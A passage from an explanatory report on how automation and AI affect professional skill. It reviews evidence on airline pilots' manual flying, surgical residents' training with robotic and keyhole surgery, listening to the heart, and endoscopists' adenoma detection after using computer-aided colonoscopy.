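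An earlier study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared the two most different groups, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains went outside the licensing limits for an ILS approach at some point, compared with two of the 30 first officers.

The long-haul crews flew the Airbus A340, which is over four times as heavy as the short-haul crews' A320, so some of the difference may come from the aircraft. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The comparison is also weak evidence about automation in particular, because long-haul pilots land rarely due to the length of their flights and would get just as few landings in an aircraft with no autopilot.

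These researchers found differences between pilots but did not measure a decline, because none of them tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. The differences fit deskilling better than never-skilling, since all the pilots had once qualified in manual flying.

In Ebbatson's sample, 77 per cent of pilots said that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. But pilots may still underestimate how much their skills have declined. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator study in which pilots thought they had kept a high degree of skill, yet flew every manoeuvre below the standard for US airline transport pilot certification.

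### Keeping track of the flight and diagnosing failures

Pilots may retain their skill at handling the controls better than other parts of manual flying. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skill but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of what came next. Casner and colleagues asked whether automation produces the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly.

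Sixteen volunteers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew a programmed route in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases when using raw instrument data and in 1 of 48 when using autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers judged the pilots' hand-eye skills largely intact, if a little rusty.

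The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight-management computer, a method all 16 had learned but none had practised recently. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but seven were off by at least two nautical miles when locating the point where a pilot must abandon the approach if the runway isn't visible. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Because the pilots could still work the equipment, Casner and colleagues concluded that the problem was keeping track of the plane's position and what to do next.

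The researchers also secretly disabled the alerting system and then introduced faults. When they made every airspeed display wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong and 15 diagnosed the problem. Yet 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning sounded, and half triggered it four or more times. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. Fourteen did so at the first warning. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest.

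About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the flight-management computer and 5 per cent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that attentive monitoring maintains cognitive skills, but easily distracted pilots might also navigate badly however much they practised.

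*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that aviation is the best-established template for deskilling. The study is weak support for such a broad claim because it had only 16 volunteers, no earlier test and no comparison group, although the 1971 experiment tested people before and after and found a similar split. Some of the weakness may not be deskilling, since three of the 16 pilots did not report considerable early training in puzzling instrument readings and may never have had much skill to lose. Casner and colleagues also warn that hand-eye skills last only if pilots master them first, so their reassuring result might not hold for a generation that trains with less manual flying.

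### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand. The aircraft was still flyable, and no airspeed display was wrong for much more than a minute.

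The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. The Airbus A330 climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed, and was stalling within a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs. The captain came back about 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the stall either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

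French investigators attributed the initial upset to inappropriate control inputs, but they thought confusion about the automation probably made it worse. The flight director's bars had disappeared and reappeared, at times showing a nose-up command, and the pilot flying may have followed them. He may also have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast, or that it could not stall. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the aircraft was still stalled.

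The crash looks more like never-skilling than deskilling, although it is often cited as a case of pilots losing their skills. Neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had little chance to learn high-altitude manual handling on the job, because rules for closely spaced traffic at cruising altitude normally require an automatic system to hold the aircraft's height.

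On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of flight AF447, reversing an acquittal from 2023. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the judges counted inadequate pilot training among the known risks that should have been dealt with sooner. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation and said the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions.

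Unlike the automation on flight 447, which disconnected without warning, the automation on Asiana flight 214 worked as designed, but the crew misunderstood it. The Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in good weather on 6 July 2013. The instrument landing system's signal for the descent path was out of service, so the crew flew a visual approach. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, and an instructor was supervising him.

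The aircraft was too high, and the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The target altitude was set above the aircraft, so it started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode where it no longer controlled speed. Nobody in the cockpit noticed this, and the speed fell more than 30 knots below the target. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

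The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed poor flying, poor monitoring and confusion about the autothrottle. It also found that the pilot would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more often in training. Asiana's policy was to use the automation as much as possible, and the NTSB recommended that the airline allow more manual flying.

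| Type of failure | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | Sharp nose-up inputs and excessive rolling at high altitude; no stall recovery | Badly managed descent; too little training in visual approaches |
| Confusion about automation | Misleading flight-director cues; possible belief that the aircraft could not stall | Accidental loss of automatic speed control; inadequate training and manuals on the modes |
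| Other causes | Iced probes, poor warning design, surprise, breakdown of teamwork | Late decision to abandon the landing, weak supervision, fatigue |

The rows overlap, because a pilot who is used to controlling speed by hand may check it out of habit and catch an autothrottle error without understanding the mode that caused it. More hand-flying on ordinary approaches might have helped the Asiana crew in this way. It would have done much less for the Air France crew, who needed practice in flying by hand at high altitude and in recognising a stall.

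### What regulators require and what they only encourage

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported in a safety alert that flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when the workload was low. The FAA issued a second alert in 2017, and in November 2022 it published *Flightpath Management*, an advisory circular on how airlines can build manual flying into their policies and training. Airlines are not legally required to follow any of the three documents.

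The binding rules mostly concern simulator training. An FAA rule issued in November 2013 requires US airline pilots to train in recovering from a full stall and to practise manually flying at slow speeds, with unreliable airspeed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals. The deadline for the new manoeuvres was March 2019. This training covers much of what the crew of flight 447 lacked.

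On ordinary flights, the main requirement is three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. The long-haul first officers in *Flying the Needles* averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90. A pilot can therefore make more than twice the legal minimum number of landings and still belong to a group that flies noticeably less precisely.

There is little evidence on whether the advice in the 2013 alert changed pilots' habits, let alone their skill. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had limited ability to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

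Airlines can also discourage manual flying without forbidding it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying manually because they don't want to trigger alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. It adds that 30 per cent of pilots at one large airline used excessive, repeated rudder movements after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. This shows a current weakness but not a decline, since there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

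The simulator rules have a firmer basis, because pilots can clearly learn a stall recovery by practising one. It is less certain that they will use it when surprised. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that included a stall. The pilots responded well when the emergency was presented as it had been in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it was unexpected. Fatal stalls in airliners are now so rare that it will probably take many years to tell from accident counts whether the 2013 rule has helped.

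### Fewer accidents with less practice

Flying became much safer over the decades in which automation took over most of the work of flying from pilots. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. If automation produced even a modest part of that improvement, it has saved far more lives than have been lost through any decline in manual skill.

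Automation almost certainly caused some of the fall in airline deaths. Autopilots don't get tired, and a computer that tracks the aircraft's position makes it harder to fly into a mountain by mistake. But engines, weather radar, collision warnings, simulators and teamwork training also improved over the same period, so the fall in deaths alone doesn't establish how much automation contributed.

The accident rate can also fall while pilots get worse at flying by hand. As an invented example, suppose crews have to rescue the aircraft by hand on one flight in 10,000 and fail one time in 100. That gives one accident per million flights. Better automation then cuts these emergencies to one flight in 100,000, but the crews are out of practice and fail one time in 20. The accident rate halves to one per two million flights, but it would have fallen to one per ten million if the crews had kept their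 old skill.

The safety record is a good reason to keep the automation, but not to stop practising manual flying. It also leaves out most of the occasions when pilots prevented an accident. An FAA working group reported in 2013 that pilots often step in to deal with malfunctions and other operational risks, and that the aviation system depends on them to do this.

Practicing manual flying on passenger flights has risks. Ebbatson opens his thesis with an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand because the weather was fairly good. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director gave no descent guidance, and they switched it off and continued using basic instrument readings. The pilot could not keep the approach stable, and the aircraft landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators named his inadequate manual flying skill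 as a significant factor, so he needed the practice, but a simulator would have been a safer place to start.

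## Open surgery and bedside examination before AI

Surgeons, unlike airline pilots, learn mostly on the job, operating on patients beside a senior surgeon who can take over. A surgical resident, a doctor in training after medical school, first watches, then helps, then does more and more of each operation. A new tool can reduce this practice even if it automates nothing. Keyhole surgery reduced it from about 1990 and surgical robots from the 2000s, well before hospitals had much AI.

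### Residents who watch the robot

Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) is the best-known study of the problem. Beane spent two years comparing how residents learned open and robotic surgery at five sites, then interviewed people about surgical training at 13 other leading US teaching hospitals.

In an open operation, the surgeon who is cutting needs someone else to hold tissue out of the way and keep the area clear of blood. The senior surgeon can't do most of the operation alone, so the resident has their hands in the patient throughout and can take on harder steps as they improve.

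The da Vinci robot has four arms that hold the instruments, and one surgeon controls them from a console about 15 feet from the patient. That surgeon can do nearly everything without help. The resident either stands at the bedside, sucking out smoke and fluid, or sits at a second console and waits for a turn.

In robotic surgery, giving the resident a turn only slows the operation down. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020), Beane describes a senior resident in two prostate operations six months apart. In the open operation, she leads much of the work, with the senior surgeon's hands next to hers. In the robotic one, which lasts four hours, she is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes. If she makes a mistake, the surgeon taps a screen to take back control, and she loses the part she would still have in an open operation. Beane told UC Santa Barbara, his university,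 that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" in robotic surgery.

Most of the residents struggled, though all of them could legally perform robotic surgery once they finished training. According to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, Beane thought that at most one in five residents at top institutions was succeeding. Those who did succeed relied on three practices that their teachers neither approved nor punished:

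- **Premature specialisation.** Some concentrated on robotic surgery as early as medical school, at the expense of general training.
- **Abstract rehearsal.** They spent long hours on simulators and watched recorded operations on YouTube, although their profession valued practice on real cases.
- **Undersupervised struggle.** They operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision. Urology residents, for example, rotated into departments whose senior surgeons were less skilled with the robot. Those surgeons were readier to hand over the controls and less able to notice poor work.

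Beane called this "shadow learning". It was bad for other people, most obviously the patients of undersupervised residents. Senior surgeons also gave more console time to residents who already operated well, which left less for those who were behind. Many of the successful residents had specialised narrowly in robotics but were heading for jobs that needed general skills.

The robot let one person do the work of two but did not do the surgeon's task itself, and the skill residents failed to acquire was the new one of operating with the robot. This is therefore never-skilling only in a loose sense. Beane provides strong evidence that residents practised little, but weaker evidence of how badly they operated, because he relied on observation and interviews and did not score their technique or follow their patients.

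Hospitals have since shown that robotic surgery need not exclude residents. *Robotic training in transplant surgery fellowship* describes a programme in which nine transplant fellows operated from the console in 91 per cent of the 692 robotic cases they covered. In nearly all of those cases a dedicated assistant stood at the bedside, so the fellow didn't have to. Fellows are more senior than residents, however, and other hospitals give trainees less support. In *Robotic surgery across surgical specialties*, an Italian survey of 735 trainees and young surgeons, a third said that experienced surgeons did not offer adequate tutoring. The share was 46 per cent in general surgery and 14 per cent in urology. More than half of all respondents had no second console at their centre.

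### The fall in open operations

Keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, replaced open operations and so gave surgeons less practice at them. The surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long instruments, and patients usually recover faster. Robotic surgery is a later form of keyhole surgery. Among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, the robotic share of four operations rose from 0.5 per cent in 2010 to 11.9 per cent in 2018, according to *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients*.

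US residents log the operations they take part in, so researchers can track the change. Bingmer, Ofshteyn and colleagues (2017) used national logs for general surgery in *Is the increase in laparoscopic procedures affecting resident open surgical experience*. Ruhotina, Cai and Burns (2026) did the same for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb, in *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents*. Sirinek, Willis and Schwesinger (2016) counted gallbladder removals at two teaching hospitals over three decades in *Who will be able to perform open biliary surgery in 2025?*

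| Open operation | Years compared | Average per graduating resident | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 1981–1990 and 2004–2013 | 70.4, then 3.6 | Sirinek and colleagues |
| Appendix removal | 2000 and 2016 | 31, then 6.3 | Bingmer and colleagues |
| Removal of part or all of the colon | 2000 and 2016 | 45.8, then 33 | Bingmer and colleagues |
| Groin hernia repair | 2000 and 2016 | 51, then 47.3 | Bingmer and colleagues |
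| Abdominal hysterectomy | 2018 and 2024 | 42.5, then 27.5 | Ruhotina and colleagues |

The gallbladder figure somewhat exaggerates the fall. When Sirinek and colleagues added operations at affiliated hospitals, the recent average rose from 3.6 to 10.2, which is still far below 70.

Residents' total number of operations held steady or rose as keyhole surgery replaced some open surgery. Across the five types of operation that Bingmer and colleagues studied, the average resident's total rose from 163 to 215, because keyhole cases went from 28 to 127. The average graduate logged 116 hysterectomies in both 2018 and 2024, but keyhole and robotic ones rose from about 50 to 70 while abdominal and vaginal ones fell. Not every kind of open surgery has declined. Vascular Specialist's *Vascular trainees better prepared for open aortic practice than commonly reported* gives an average of 36.1 open operations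 on the aorta, the body's main artery, for graduating vascular residents, with no downward trend.

The logs record practice but don't measure skill. Residents fill them in themselves and may differ over what counts as having done an operation. The official minimums don't help much either, because nobody has shown that they correspond to competence. The US accrediting body recently raised its minimum for abdominal hysterectomies from 15 to 20, and Ruhotina and colleagues calculated that more than 30 per cent of the class of 2024 would have fallen short of the new minimum. It is unknown whether those graduates operate worse than the rest.

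*Evaluation of robotic exposure among gynecological surgeons* cites a national survey in Ireland in which trainees' confidence in performing abdominal and vaginal hysterectomies fell significantly between 2014 and 2021. But confidence is a poor guide to skill, as with the pilots who overestimated how well they could fly.

### When a keyhole operation has to become an open one

Surgeons switch from keyhole to open surgery when they can't see well enough, when inflammation makes it unsafe to continue, or when they can't stop the bleeding. They are then in much the same position as a pilot whose autopilot has disconnected. In the 1980s, residents learned open gallbladder surgery on both easy and hard cases. Now most open cases are ones that surgeons could not finish by keyhole surgery or thought too risky to start that way.

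*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of hard gallbladder operations, treats the old level of open skill as no longer attainable in residency and advises young surgeons to call a more experienced colleague. The advice is sensible, but it works only while surgeons with that experience are still practicing. One who finished residency in 1990, at the end of the decade when residents did 70 open gallbladder operations, was probably in their late sixties by 2026. Bainbridge described the same problem in automated control rooms, where the first supervisors had learned to run the process by hand but their successors had not.

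The largest recent figures on conversion come from Fong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *A 10-Year Real-world Assessment of Longitudinal Outcomes Following Bailout Procedures*. They examined 384,948 keyhole gallbladder operations for acute inflammation in New York and Florida from 2012 to 2021. When surgeons could not finish as planned, they had three main ways out:

| What the surgeon did | Patients | Bile duct injury within a year | Later endoscopic treatment of the bile ducts |
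|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to open surgery | 1,370 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| Removed part of the gallbladder by keyhole | 2,646 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Left the gallbladder in and drained it with a tube | 1,432 | 0.3% | 8.8% |

A bile duct injury is a serious complication that can need major repair, so a rate of 4.4 per cent is bad. The study cannot show that surgeons' lack of practice in open surgery was to blame, because the researchers had no information on each surgeon's experience of it. Surgeons probably converted the worst cases to open surgery, and the statistical adjustments may not have captured how bad those cases were. Some surgeons may also have converted because they had already injured the duct or suspected they had, which is a standard reason to convert.

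Aneurysm surgery is a closer comparison. Surgeons once repaired a bulging abdominal aorta only through an open abdomen, but now they often do it from inside the artery. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2022) reported on a study of 7,594 patients and 542 surgeons, in which open repairs had better outcomes when the surgeon did more than seven a year and the hospital's death rate was low. This suggests that practice matters, although busy surgeons may also have better teams or choose their patients differently. The study also covered planned operations and how often surgeons currently operate, whereas switching from a repair inside the artery to an open one tests skills the surgeon learned perhaps ten years ago and has rarely used since.

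A young surgeon in a difficult keyhole operation may therefore harm the patient by converting to open surgery and doing it badly, or by continuing with keyhole surgery for too long out of fear of opening. Mannino, Toro and colleagues (2019), in *Open conversion for laparoscopically difficult cholecystectomy is still a valid solution*, weighed young surgeons' lack of open training against the danger of persisting with keyhole surgery, and called the balance an unresolved problem.

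### Chehade's reply

At a conference reported in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and senior executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can now deal with many of those complications by other means. He expected medicine to find similar solutions for AI, provided people worked at it.

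Gallbladder surgery partly supports his view. In the data from New York and Florida, conversion to open surgery fell from 0.6 per cent of operations in 2012 to 0.3 per cent in 2021, while partial removal by keyhole surgery rose from 0.2 to 1.4 per cent. Partial removal gave surgeons an alternative to conversion, apparently with fewer bile duct injuries. But about 2 per cent of patients who had a partial removal later needed a second operation to complete it, and more than half of those operations were open.

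Bowel surgery fits his argument much less well. Ebrahimian, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Association of hospital volume with conversion to open from minimally invasive colectomy*, studied planned operations for diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the colon, across the US from 2017 to 2019. Surgeons planned 39 per cent of the operations as open from the start, and they switched to open surgery in 12.3 per cent of the operations they began by keyhole or robot. Surgeons who operate on inflamed bowels therefore still need to know how to open an abdomen.

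After adjustment, patients whose surgeons switched from keyhole to open surgery were no more likely to die in hospital than patients whose keyhole operation went to plan, though they had more infections and other complications. But many surgeons working in those years had trained when open colon surgery was more common, so the result is weak evidence of how patients will do under the next generation of surgeons.

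A falling conversion rate is also ambiguous. It may mean that surgeons have better techniques, or that surgeons who never learned open surgery are reluctant to switch to it. Ebrahimian and colleagues found that hospitals converted less often if they did more keyhole colon operations and more often if they did more open ones, which is consistent with both explanations.

To test Chehade's claim, researchers would have to follow every patient with severe disease, including those whose surgeon continued with keyhole surgery, and link each result to the surgeon's own record of open operations. The claim would be strongly supported if conversions kept falling while injuries and deaths in the whole group stayed level or fell, even as the older surgeons retired. It would be in doubt if surgeons with few open operations had worse results in equally difficult cases, either after converting or because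 they converted too late. Part of this is clearly feasible, since Beiles and Walker, in *Mortality after open aortic aneurysm surgery by Australasian surgeons*, used a surgical audit to separate surgeons who completed their training before 2006 from those who finished later. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for conversions.

*Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review of robotic gallbladder removal, raises the concern that residents who train more on the robot will learn less of ordinary keyhole technique. Chehade's argument would then have to hold for keyhole surgery too.

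### Listening to the heart

Doctors have listened to the heart with a stethoscope for two centuries. A faulty valve or a hole between the chambers often makes a murmur, and a skilled listener can tell many of these murmurs apart. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, shows the valves and blood flow directly and is far better for diagnosis.

In *Cardiac Auscultatory Skills of Internal Medicine and Family Practice Trainees* (1997), Salvatore Mangione and Linda Nieman played recordings of 12 common heart sounds and murmurs to 453 residents and 88 medical students. The residents identified about 20 per cent of the recordings, which was not significantly better than the students. They also improved little from one year of training to the next, so this looks more like never-skilling than deskilling.

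Later results are better but still poor. *Comparison of Cardiac Auscultation Features on Four Different Simulation Mannequins* tested paediatric residents, who named the type of murmur correctly about half the time and the diagnosis about a third of the time. The higher scores don't show that skills have improved since 1997, because the sounds, questions and trainees all differed.

Echocardiography probably explains only part of this. A surgical robot takes operating time away from a resident, but doctors who have a scanner can still listen to any patient's heart with a stethoscope. The scan could even help a learner by showing, within a day or so, whether they had heard correctly. But it removes much of the reason to become good at listening, since a doctor who hears something odd will order a scan anyway.

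Teaching had also lapsed. The mannequin study cites a 1993 US survey in which three-quarters of internal medicine programmes and two-thirds of cardiology programmes had no structured teaching in listening to the heart. In *Simulation-guided auscultatory training before graduation is associated with better auscultatory skills*, residents who had practised on simulators before graduating did better. Even a little teaching may help. In *Do you hear what you see?*, 135 first-year medical students trained on seven recorded cases and then correctly diagnosed 59 to 68 per cent of the test recordings, depending on whether they had trained with a visual trace of the sounds. Half of the test recordings were ones they had just practised on, which made the test easier.

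Schools may have stopped teaching students to listen to the heart because echocardiography made the skill seem less important, in which case echocardiography would still be the underlying cause. None of these studies can show that, because none has scores from before echocardiography became common. Listening to the heart is difficult, and earlier residents may have been much less good at it than later ones imagine.

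The stethoscope is still useful alongside echocardiography, because doctors have to decide whom to scan. About half of all children have a harmless murmur at some point, while only about 1 per cent are born with heart disease. A paediatrician who can't tell a harmless murmur from a sign of heart disease has to refer many healthy children or risk missing a sick one.

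## Colonoscopy: do specialists detect less when AI is switched off?

Skill at colonoscopy is better documented than skill at listening to the heart, because when AI arrived, many clinics were already tracking how often their doctors found precancerous growths. At least four groups of researchers have used such figures to study how doctors perform without the software after working with it, and one group, in Poland, found a decline.

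### How doctors look for polyps

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the gut with a camera) guides a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while inspecting the lining for small growths called polyps. Guidelines recommend at least six minutes of inspection. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so removing them prevents some cancers.

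*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that endoscopists miss about 26 per cent of all adenomas in a single colonoscopy, and 9 per cent of advanced ones, which are larger or look more abnormal under a microscope. Some missed polyps never appear on the screen because they lie behind a fold, while others appear but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them.

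Computer-aided detection (CADe) helps with polyps that appear on the screen. A neural network analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist still steers the camera and judges whether the box contains a polyp or a false alarm, such as a bit of stool. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites counts of 26 or 27 false alarms per colonoscopy, most of them lasting only a moment.

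The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend a minimum of 25 per cent. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because a high rate reflects careful inspection. CADe could raise the rate just by highlighting tiny adenomas already in view, making it a weaker measure of how well an endoscopist protects patients from cancer.

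In trials, CADe raises the ADR. A pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, cited in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), found a rate of 44.7 per cent with CADe and 36.7 per cent without it. Results in routine practice are less consistent. Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried CADe for three months, found no significant difference in ADR (40.1 per cent with it and 41.8 per cent without), and did not keep it. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, no randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

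### The fall in four Polish clinics

Four Polish clinics introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial called ACCEPT. The equipment automatically switched the software on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from days without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the change, to give the doctors time to adjust.

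The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. These were their results:

| Type of colonoscopy | Number | At least one adenoma found | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Unassisted, after AI arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), meaning the endoscopists found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. The rate fell at all four clinics.

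The rate with AI was also lower than the unassisted rate before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues concluded from this that trials of CADe may exaggerate its benefit. The trials compare CADe with unassisted colonoscopy, often by doctors who also use the software, so if using it makes those doctors worse without it, CADe looks more helpful than it is. Zhou replied that one would first have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. If Budzyń and colleagues are right, CADe should look less helpful in trials where those doctors had not used AI.

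Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare. The confidence interval for the change in their average runs from about −0.03 to 0.03, so the true average could have fallen or risen by about half.

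### Were the patients different?

The most serious objection is that patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The clinics could then take more patients from their waiting lists who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy, and the number of these colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

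Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had adjusted for the patients' sex and for whether they were over 60, and the fall remained. The second group also contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so its rate should have been higher. But the clinics hadn't recorded a reason for 37 per cent of the colonoscopies, and people from further down a waiting list may differ in ways that age and sex don't capture. A healthier group of patients would also explain why the rate with AI was lower than the old unassisted rate.

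The number of adenomas found per patient slightly favours this explanation. Among patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.9 both before and after. Inattentive doctors should also have missed some second and third adenomas, which would have lowered this average. But the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the near doubling in colonoscopies could have left doctors tired or short of time. The doctors' total workload probably rose by less, because the figures exclude the screening colonoscopies they had stopped doing. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which would show whether the doctors were hurrying.

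Chance is a weaker objection than it may seem, because the researchers pooled the results of all 19 doctors. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own ADR might vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in so small a sample. That is true of a single doctor, who did only about 40 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, but the pooled rate varies less by chance.

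Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones, may partly explain why the detection rate fell more at some clinics than at others. The rate fell by 12.1 percentage points at the clinic where it started highest, at 39.7 per cent, and by much less at the two where it started lowest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but regression to the mean can't easily account for the overall fall, because they did not choose the four clinics for their high rates.

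The five women among the 19 doctors also accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall, though they did only about a quarter of the colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. With so few doctors, something unrelated to AI at one or two clinics could have greatly affected the result.

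### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the fall was real and AI caused it, it may not have been a loss of skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues defended their short study period by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so little time. This inadvertently supports Osmani's point, because it implies that AI was unlikely to have changed their skills much either.

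The doctors had also kept practising without AI. Not counting screening and excluded colonoscopies, they averaged about 42 unassisted colonoscopies each before AI arrived and 34 after. Unlike long-haul pilots, who rarely land, they still searched for polyps without AI in about half of their colonoscopies.

Reduced attention is a more plausible explanation, and it is close to the one the researchers give. They suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it, and they told GI & Hepatology News that the results pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues (2022) in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when CADe was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, interpret this as endoscopists waiting for the software's boxes instead of searching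 systematically. Endoscopists who kept that habit when working without AI would miss polyps they could still recognise. But Troya and colleagues measured eye movements with the software on, so nobody has shown that the habit carries over to work without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that an endoscopist who relies on software to spot polyps may spend more effort exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. This might be a good trade, as long as hospitals preserve enough unaided skill for when the software fails. The Polish results don't support this hypothesis, though it is reasonable. The study did not measure how well the doctors exposed the lining, and nothing it did measure clearly improved.

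A test with recorded colonoscopies could help separate a loss of skill from a drop in effort. Researchers would ask the same doctors to mark every polyp in the recordings, before they start using AI and again some months later. The doctors would probably concentrate because they knew they were being tested. If they did as well as before in the test but found fewer adenomas in the clinic, the problem would be effort. If they did worse in both, that would suggest they had lost some ability to recognise polyps.

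In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists for much longer. Their hospital in Yokohama installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room from January 2021 to December 2023. The researchers then matched patients on characteristics such as age, sex and the reason for the colonoscopy, which left 2,356 in each group. According to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part, none of them novices.

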